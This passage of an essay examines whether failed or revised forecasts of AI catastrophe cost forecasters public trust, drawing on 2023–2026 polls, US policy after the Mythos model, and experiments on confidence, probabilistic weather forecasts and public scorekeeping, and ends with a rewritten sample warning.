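| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new and the pause letter was in the news. Since then the share who are mainly concerned has stayed between 50 and 52 percent. The 2026 survey had about 3,500 respondents, so a difference of a point or two is too small to show a real change.

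Attitudes to AI changed more in another series, the annual survey that Gallup runs with Bentley University. They improved for two years and then cooled in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Semafor reported that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to nearly 40 percent. The two years of improvement are consistent with people beginning to shrug off the warnings of 2023, but also with people getting used to a helpful product.

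Polls on the pace of AI show a similar pattern, though only for 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 percent held that view in February. A YouGov poll (2026) put the figure at 71 percent in May, and AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put it at 64 percent in October. Because the pollsters worded their questions differently, these figures show a steady majority, not a rise and fall.

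Quinnipiac University Poll's March edition of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans' use of AI had grown while their opinions of it had worsened. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's readers had thought that familiarity with AI might instead convince people it was harmless, but so far that has not happened in the United States.

### Believing the warning without trusting the speaker

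In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent of respondents were very concerned and 35 percent were somewhat concerned. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a comparison of five surveys for Our World in Data, Roser (2026) takes the combined 73 percent to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but because the question contains both "could" and "potentially", people can say they are concerned even if they think the risk is small.

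The figures are lower when the question is worded more firmly. In March, YouGov found 41 percent concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. The three polls also differ in date and sample, but the wording surely explains much of the gap between 73 and 27 percent.

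In the same poll, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and only about 2 percent thought extinction likely and included it. Past false alarms probably don't explain this, because someone who had stopped believing the warnings would not have called extinction likely. People may doubt that anyone can do much about the risk. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63 percent of voters in an early 2026 poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in 2023.

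Worry about AI is also a poor measure of trust in the people who warn about it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), the September survey, found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 percent had a lot. Yet *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll, reported the same month, in which most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that their technology could destroy humanity. These findings are compatible, just as a smoker can distrust a tobacco company and still believe it when it admits that cigarettes kill. Distrust can even add to the worry, since a person who thinks AI companies are reckless has reason to fear their products without having heard a forecast.

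Many people who worry about AI are also worried mainly about its misuse. Asked to choose, 52 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac survey were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own.

Researchers and campaigners outside the AI companies have the most to lose from a reputation for false alarms. No poll appears to have asked every year since 2023 how much the public trusts them, though such a poll would be useful.

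### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics think warnings of extinction do harm even before they fail, by distracting people from the problems AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Different groups read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits.

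The catastrophe headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms, which worried them more than extinction did. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. But participants read a few headlines in one sitting rather than hearing the same alarm for years, and the experiments did not test what people think when the catastrophe fails to arrive. Even if voters can worry about both problems, the two could still compete for a parliament's limited time.

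### Washington before and after Mythos

The boldest claims that the warnings had been discredited came from the White House. David Sacks posted his criticism of "Doomer narratives" on 9 August 2025, two days after the release of GPT-5. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the full text. Sacks wrote that the doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible in a rapid take-off. He added that "this could change", a caveat that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) repeated.

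Sacks was right that the companies were close together, closer than AI 2027 had predicted. But AI 2027 predicted no take-off before 2027, so the companies' closeness before then could not refute its prediction of one.

Sacks's colleague Krishnan spoke up again when Kokotajlo lengthened his forecast that November. According to Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Krishnan was angry at having been misled. This is about the closest thing in the public record to a policymaker losing trust because a forecast changed, but Krishnan had already dismissed the idea of imminent AGI three months earlier.

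President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Both events came before the publication of AI 2027 and the release of GPT-5, so the disappointments of 2025 cannot have caused the administration's hostility, though they gave the administration a better argument for it.

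Sacks kept up the attack for months. Roytburg (2025) recounts in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that in November Sacks blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race.

Government policy then changed within a few weeks. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, officials decided the model's hacking ability was a risk to national security, and the White House opposed the company's plan to expand access from 50 companies to about 120. By May the administration was discussing government review of new models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their new models.

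On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asking companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach.

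The system soon looked less voluntary in practice. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as de facto licensing under a framework the government had still not published. By June, some AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were complaining that his improvised controls were worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

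Platformer's writer, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, concluded that officials had come to see the safety concerns as more than hand-wringing. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute also saw a "vibe shift", but he said in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the priority seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The administration could have been acting both out of concern about safety and to hurt Anthropic.

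Neither explanation requires anyone in the White House to have regained trust in AI forecasters. The order sets up classified tests of how well a model can hack, and it does not mention AI escaping human control. Officials acted on an ability that their own agencies could examine, which they could do even if they still thought the forecasters were cranks. This is reassuring about dangers that show up in tests before they do much damage, but less so about a danger that might not.

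State legislatures are a separate audience. Platformer noted that in the spring, Trump officials were pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency. The officials probably would not have done this if the bills had no support.

### Doubts among sympathisers

The people interviewed in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* in December 2025 had kept their beliefs. They included Kokotajlo, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI. But interviewing the most committed people is a poor way to find out whether a movement is losing supporters, because anyone who had drifted away would probably not be interviewed.

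Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has put much of its effort into AI safety. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a 2025 post on the movement's online forum, argued that the movement should prepare for the possibility that it had been wrong. The author noted that the forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from 2030 to 2033 since the start of the year. Moving a date once can be a reasonable adjustment, but at some point it becomes the same mistake repeated. The author did not claim to know where that point lies, and suggested that people treat each delay as a reason to rethink the subject from the beginning, even if they reach the same conclusions.

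Several people who replied thought the post too confident, but they disagreed on how to answer it. One wanted to admit more uncertainty and defend AI safety work on its expected value, as people did before ChatGPT, but wondered whether such modesty would make the movement less effective if the danger turned out to be close. Another thought it reasonable for the movement to devote a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year to a problem others neglected. A third objected that the money might otherwise have gone to nuclear disarmament or better international relations, so AI safety work could do net harm if the danger was not real.

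This was mostly an argument about how much to bet, and one forum thread cannot show how many people changed their minds. Figures for donations, job applications or departures would be better evidence. But opinion in this group moved back quickly. Short timelines had regained ground by early 2026, and METR's report on Anthropic shortened them further in November. Sympathisers seem to have been responding, sensibly, to the apparent speed of AI progress rather than to the passing of predicted dates, few of which had arrived.

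### The dismissals of 2025

People who declare a danger disproved can also be wrong, and they should lose trust when they are. At the start of 2026, a writer for the magazine The Argument reviewed predictions about AI in 2025 and was struck by how badly those based on "vibes" had done. Some people had assumed AI would have no economic effect because they disliked it, while others had assumed the gains would arrive smoothly because they liked technology.

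Marcus responded to Kokotajlo's longer forecast with a prediction specific enough to check, writing that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". The term ends in January 2029, so this prediction is not yet due. He added that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not come this decade. This overstated their agreement, because Kokotajlo's median of around 2030 meant close to even odds that it would.

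Publishing a confident dismissal should risk more credibility than publishing a hedged warning. Suppose an audience trusts Marcus and Kokotajlo equally, and understands Marcus to put the chance of AGI by January 2029 at 2 percent and Kokotajlo to put it at 40 percent. Trust in Kokotajlo should fall from 50 to 38 percent if AGI does not arrive by then, and trust in Marcus should fall from 50 to about 5 percent if it does.

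This kind of accounting seems to be rare. Sacks left his post as the White House's lead on AI in the spring of 2026 for a seat on a presidential advisory council, and nothing suggests that his remarks about doomers were the reason. In August he was still a prominent opponent of regulation. He accused Anthropic's chief executive of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences, and drew a response from Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Krishnan announced in June that he was leaving the White House and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Marcus had a large enough audience in September to be one of the main voices against Coxon.

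Mythos did not prove Sacks wrong about superintelligence, and the leading companies could stay close together for years. But the events of 2026 did undermine the inference from "no take-off yet" to "the doomers were wrong". People who draw that inference rarely name a date by which to check it, so newspapers have no particular day on which to report its failure.

### What else could have moved opinion

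Poll results can stay flat because two large effects cancel out. If real incidents made 6 percent of Americans become mainly concerned about AI, while fatigue with the warnings made another 6 percent stop being mainly concerned, the Pew series would look the same as it does now.

The 73 percent is hard to interpret because it may reflect a few alarming weeks. Many incidents occurred in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. However, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little, from 55 percent in March to 53 percent in September, despite a summer of break-ins and a very public resignation.

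Fear of job losses may matter more than any of this. Nearly eight in ten people in the Gallup survey expected AI to reduce American jobs over the next decade. A person who fears for her job will tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast even if she has never heard of AI 2027. The models also improved a great deal, and in March a slight majority told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Such rapid progress would tend to make the warnings more believable, and could hide any damage from earlier ones.

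Party affiliation also makes the polls harder to interpret. In June 2026, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a much wider gap on a stronger question, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. Republicans may have discounted the warnings because the warnings seemed to fail, or because officials from their own party had spent a year mocking the people who gave them. Polls that measure only worry do not show which explanation is right.

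A more basic problem is that the dates of the best-known warnings had not passed by December 2026, so no poll could yet have measured how the public responds when one of them fails. At most, the 2026 polls measured a response to headlines that treated a revised forecast as a failure.

### A study that could isolate the effect

An experiment could remove most of these confounders. Everyone in a large random sample would read the same new warning. Two groups would get it from a real AI researcher, and one of them would first read, truthfully, that an earlier forecast by that researcher had failed. A third group would read about the failed forecast and then get the warning from somebody else in AI safety, which would show whether the loss of credibility spreads to the rest of the field. The experimenters would ask how much people believed the warning. To measure response separately from credibility,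 they would also give people a way to act on it, such as donating part of their fee or writing to their representative.

The study would need about 7,200 people, with 2,400 in each group, because the effect may be small. In the British weather game, a history of false alarms reduced what people would pay for protection by about 8 percent. A similar effect here might reduce the share who act from 50 to 46 percent. A sample of this size would give the study an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the usual standard of significance.

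Reading about a failed prediction in a survey is still a weak substitute for living through one. If 2027 ends without the take-off that AI 2027 predicted, researchers could study how people respond to a real failure. They would have to question people before the end of 2027 and question the same people again early in 2028, unlike the Los Angeles earthquake survey, which began too late. They could then compare the change in trust among people who had heard of AI 2027 with the change among people who had not. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a rise in unemployment, would not bias the comparison. A new hacking incident might bias it, because people who have heard of the scenario probably follow AI news more closely.

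Policymakers are harder to study because there are so few of them. Congress has 535 voting members, and most would not answer a questionnaire. But committees publish their witness lists, so researchers could at least check whether people whose forecasts have failed are invited back less often than their colleagues.

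## Ways of warning that put less trust at risk

The writer who searched for failed predictions of AI catastrophe wanted people to hedge their warnings and admit uncertainty, so that critics would have less to use against them later. A reader replied that hedged language does not produce urgent political action. The reader thought overconfidence damages credibility mainly with technical experts, that voters and politicians matter more now, and that anyone who wants the nuance can look it up.

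Experiments give some support to the claim that confidence persuades, but much less to the claim that ordinary people won't mind when a confident speaker turns out to be wrong.

### What confidence gains and what it costs

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with invented court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes the first experiment in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. Forty-eight students each read one of four versions of a transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain, and in half the versions was wrong about when a thief had left a room. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made the error, but less credible when both did.

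In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They favoured the confident witness until they learned that both had made a mistake unrelated to the accident, about what they were doing earlier that day. They then favoured the less confident one. An AI researcher who is certain about a date may similarly lose credibility on the danger itself if she gets the date wrong.

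Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs. Better guesses gave them a better chance of a cash prize. Each person had a fictional adviser who was either about 95 percent or about 30 percent confident, and whose first five answers were either all right or all wrong. Among people who saw the correct weights, the confident adviser who was wrong got the lowest credibility rating, 2.23, compared with 2.84 for the unsure adviser who was wrong. Advisers who had been right scored 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if unsure.

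A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants could check the advice. On average, people who never learned how accurate their adviser was moved their guesses 93 percent of the way towards a confident adviser's answer and 60 percent of the way towards an unsure one's. Others could find out by giving up one of their lottery tickets, but did so only 22 percent of the time, and they checked confident advisers less often than unsure ones.

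Overconfidence also damaged an adviser's reputation more than his influence. When people could see for free whether an adviser had been right, they relied more on accurate advisers, but an adviser's confidence did not significantly affect how much they followed him.

A forecast about 2030 resembles the advice that nobody could check. A campaigner who sounds certain today may well win more support than one who gives odds, and will lose credibility only if the date passes and the forecast has not come true. That risk could be worth taking for someone who needs a law passed this year and will never need the public's trust again. For anyone who may have to give another warning, sounding certain raises *d* in the break-even formula, the share of the later response that a failed warning destroys. Political opponents will point out the error, so the public may not have to look for it.

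### Stating the odds

A speaker can give odds without sounding timid. The audience learns almost nothing from "AI might potentially become a concern." A speaker can instead be uncertain about the outcome but definite about what to do, as in "There is a 10 percent chance that this kills everyone, which is far too high, and Parliament should require outside testing this year." The experiments on witnesses and advisers did not test messages like this, so they don't show whether the reader's objection to hedging applies here.

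The best evidence for stating odds comes from weather forecasts. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) analysed the choices of 398 students who advised schools on whether to close for snow. Each made 130 decisions, using forecasts adapted from a real storm in 2017. Half saw only the predicted snow depth, and half also saw the chance of six inches or more, the depth at which a school should close.

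Seeing the probability of heavy snow lowered the odds of a worse trust rating by about 20 percent. It also slightly reduced the effect of forecast errors on trust. Each inch of error raised the odds of a worse rating by 17 percent for students who saw only the depth, and by 13 percent for those who also saw the probability. Students who saw the probability also made better decisions, as did players who saw probabilities in LeClerc and Joslyn's icy-road game.

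These probabilities were roughly calibrated. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, heavy snow came half the time regardless of the forecast probability, and stating probabilities did not increase trust. Nobody knows whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are calibrated, so stating probabilities may not have the same benefit there. A forecaster can at least show that her probabilities for nearer events have been well calibrated.

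In the discussion under *Consider chilling out in 2028*, its author doubted that most people could make any use of a 10 percent chance of disaster, because they would take it to mean either that the disaster would not happen or that it was certain. The example of the students only partly answers this doubt, because they had 130 chances to get used to the numbers, while a newspaper reader may see one number once. Adding that the event probably won't happen by the stated date might prevent the worst misunderstanding, but it would make the headline less exciting.

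### Changing a forecast in public

In October 2016, forecasters warned on a Wednesday that historic winds would hit western Washington State that Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly shrinking, but they wanted to seem consistent, so they did not immediately tone down the public forecast. Saturday was merely windy, and critics around the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

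*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) reports three experiments on whether it is worth keeping forecasts consistent. It analyses the answers of 683 students, who saw forecasts on Monday and Tuesday for Wednesday's snow, advised a school, and then learned how much had fallen. Changing the forecast lowered trust by 0.24, 0.34 and 0.61 standard deviations in the three experiments, while getting the final forecast wrong lowered it by 0.79, 0.69 and 0.79.

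The third experiment was the fairest comparison, because every change and every error was two inches and was enough to alter the right decision. These were the average trust ratings on its six-point scale:

| | Tuesday's forecast was right | Tuesday's forecast was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast both days | 3.70 | 3.11 |
| Forecast changed on Tuesday | 3.21 | 2.89 |

Being right from the start is best for a forecaster, but once new evidence contradicts her forecast, she can only revise it or stand by it. Forecasters who revised and were right received an average trust rating of 3.21, compared with 3.11 for those who stood by their forecast and were wrong. This difference could be due to chance, but it was larger and statistically significant in the other two experiments. Revising therefore loses some trust compared with being right from the start, but refusing to revise does not prevent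 that loss.

In the 2023 experiment, revisions even raised trust a little. Each extra inch of change lowered the odds of a worse rating by about 8 percent. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that people may have taken the change as a sign of uncertainty. Most of the revisions were also upward, and the snow usually turned out deeper still, so the revisions brought the forecast closer to the actual depth. The AI 2027 forecasts shifted to later dates in 2025 and back toward earlier ones in 2026, and readers may give less credit for revisions that change direction.

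The students also saw both forecasts and the outcome within a few minutes. People who read about an AI timeline may see only a headline about a change, years before they can learn whether it was right. Forecasters can reduce the damage by revising on a fixed schedule and printing the old and new figures for the same milestone side by side, so readers don't have to compare a mode with a median.

Giving a probability for a fixed date also lets readers check for bias. The earlier forecaster gave AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2030. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, her 2030 figure should fall to 37.5 percent. If it has, the figure becomes 100 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures average 50 percent (0.8 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 100), so she should not expect her 2030 figure to rise or fall on average. If her figures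 over many such forecasts keep falling by more than uneventful years alone would explain, she has been starting too high.

In their snow forecast experiments, Burgeno and Joslyn changed the predicted amount of snow, not the advice, and they warn that people may be less tolerant of changing advice. A group that calls for a pause, drops the demand when its timeline lengthens and revives it a year later could therefore lose more trust than the experiments suggest. It would do better to ask for measures it would still want if its timeline moved by a few years.

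### Explaining a mistake afterwards

In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) tested whether a good excuse restores trust. They told 108 people about two witnesses to a car accident who had identified the same man as a passenger, one confidently and one with doubts. On a six-point scale, the confident witness's credibility fell from 4.38 to 2.67 when people learned that he had identified the wrong man. It recovered to 4.07 when they learned that the real passenger had an identical twin. The doubtful witness's credibility stayed close to 4 throughout. In an earlier experiment, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney also found that credibility depends on whether a source was justified in believing what it said.

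In a second experiment, by contrast, the confident witness was right, but his rating dropped from 4.79 to 3.43 after a camera showed that he could not have seen the passenger's face. A forecaster who names the right year for a bad reason may not get much credit either.

Participants learned about the twin from the experimenters, whom they had no reason to doubt. A forecaster's explanation of her own failure can sound like an excuse. It will be more convincing if she published her evidence beforehand, or if someone independent examines what went wrong.

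The hazard cases give less direct evidence. Many people in the tornado survey already excused false alarms as reasonable warnings, which suggests that they would accept a good explanation. But Guadeloupe's residents apparently remained unhappy about the evacuation even though the volcano's explosions continued, so an explanation may do little for people who have already suffered a lot because of a warning.

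### Replacing the date with a test

A conditional warning takes the form "if a model can do X, then Y is needed." It gives no date, so nobody can call it a failure while models still cannot do X.

OpenAI's 2023 preparedness framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. A model reached "high" for biological and similar weapons if, for example, it gave people with basic training enough help to create such a threat. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's models reached that level during 2025. But a company that writes its own test can also withdraw it. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April of that year, so nobody could say whether its models had reached "high" in that area.

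A campaigner who wants a warning that outsiders can check could propose a trial in which beginners try a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills as making a dangerous virus. If twice as many succeed with an AI model's help as with a search engine, the developer would have to restrict that help to approved scientists.

A model then crosses the line, the developer ignores her, and three years pass without an attack. If the model created a 2 percent chance of an attack each year, the chance of three years without one was 94 percent (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98), so those years are weak evidence for critics who call her warning a false alarm. The restriction could still have been worth having. If it cost $50 million a year and would have prevented a $10 billion loss, the cost-loss ratio was 0.5 percent, well below the 2 percent annual chance of an attack. If the developer had obeyed her, three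 years without an attack would have been even weaker evidence against her warning, because the restriction might have prevented one.

Even with the condition, the campaigner should therefore say at the start how likely harm is once a model crosses the line, and that in any one year there will most likely be none. Her test could also be wrong, because a model that succeeds at a harmless task may not succeed with a real weapon.

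Waiting for a test to show that models have reached a threshold can also leave too little time to build the safeguard. Somebody still has to forecast when models will reach it, or set an earlier threshold that leaves time to prepare.

Graded levels like OpenAI's can help, because preparations for "high" can begin at "medium". The experiments with probabilities give graded alerts some indirect support, since a scale conveys more information than a simple alarm. But a word such as "high" is much vaguer than a number. OpenAI's levels described what a model could do, and a reader could easily mistake them for the chance of a catastrophe.

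### Keeping score in public

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. It keeps the original wording and gives a reason for each grade. Of the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong.

The success rate is 48 percent, or 67 percent if every partial success counts as a full one. The difference matters because the forecasters graded their own predictions, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partial successes. The latest batch of ten predictions had only two full successes and five partial ones.

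The report's missed predictions often got the direction right but the date wrong. In 2018, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

The scorecard would be more useful if it included probabilities. A forecaster who gave each prediction a 50 percent chance would look well calibrated with 33 correct out of 69, but one who gave each a 90 percent chance should have got about 62 right. Without the probabilities, readers cannot tell bold forecasting from overconfidence.

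A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected numerical forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

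| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Score on simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

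These forecasters mostly did not exaggerate about the technology, although they are the sort of people critics accuse of exaggerating. They were too optimistic about software but underestimated hacking scores and revenue. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI's rating for biological and similar weapons would rise to "high". Their clearest exaggeration was about how much the public would care. AI 2027 made the same error, according to its own grading of the scenario.

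A good score for one year is weak evidence about who is right about the longer term. In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so the results gave no reason to prefer either group's timeline. Forecasts of revenue are also much easier to score than forecasts of whether people will lose control of AI. A public record can show that a forecaster is careful with numbers, but she will still need to argue separately for a warning about extinction.

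### Agreeing in advance what would count as wrong

*Consider chilling out in 2028* compares itself to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell shares if the price falls to a set level. Its author hoped people would link to the post 31 months later, but admitted to not knowing how to define a world that felt "basically like it does today", so two people could easily disagree in 2028 about whether the time to rethink had come.

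Readers also disagreed about the date. One suggested 2032 or 2034 instead of 2028, because growth in computing power would probably have slowed by then if AI had not already transformed the world. Another defended 2028 as a test of the most widely promoted scenarios, which had named years around 2027. This reader argued that people worried by those scenarios should reconsider if those years were uneventful. The reader who had objected that most forecasts pointed to later years accepted that the coverage was biased towards short timelines and would leave many people thinking forecasters had been confident in short timelines.

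An AI 2027 co-author joined the discussion to say that he had sincerely believed the timeline was that short. By then he had moved his median estimate to the end of 2028. He addressed the suspicion that the date was chosen to frighten people, but not what he would concede if the date passed without the forecast coming true.

Another reader pointed out that superintelligence arriving later than predicted would be very little evidence of how dangerous it would be. The obvious test of the danger is to build one, which the reader compared to pulling a trigger to find out whether a gun is loaded. People could agree now on weaker signs. For example, the reader would worry less if progress came to need even more computing power than the trend implied, or if AI methods improved more slowly despite better coding tools.

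A useful agreement would name the event, the date, the probability and a judge. It would also specify which excuses would be accepted if the event didn't happen on time. The November 2026 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 applies only if nobody deliberately slows development. The forecasters could define slowing now, for example as a law that stops large training runs or a pause of at least three months at a leading company. If they wait until 2028, critics will suspect them of choosing a definition that excuses a failed forecast.

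### A warning rewritten

Suppose a researcher has drafted this warning: "AI will slip out of human control by 2028, and then it will kill us. Governments must act before it is too late." Someone who remembers it in 2029 will remember that it gave a date and presented the outcome as certain.

The version below states the odds, shows the revision and points to the evidence, the remedies with the most experimental support. It adds a condition and a way to score the prediction, which have less support but little downside. The odds come first because this version is much longer and a newspaper will shorten it.

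> An AI company probably won't have a model that can replace its human researchers by the end of 2028, but I think there is a 30 percent chance. If one does, I put the chance that people lose control of AI as a result at 10 percent. The combined chance is 3 percent, which is far too high. Governments should start testing the most capable models now. If independent testers find that a model can do a research team's work for a year without help, its developer should train nothing stronger until outside inspectors have approved its safeguards. I have published the measurements behind these figures. Last year I put the first figure at 20 percent, and I raised it because of faster progress on long research tasks. Every January I will publish a new figure for the same date, next to the old ones. If the testers have found no such model by the end of 2028, that should count somewhat against my forecasting,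 and I will say so, but it would not show whether such a model would be safe.
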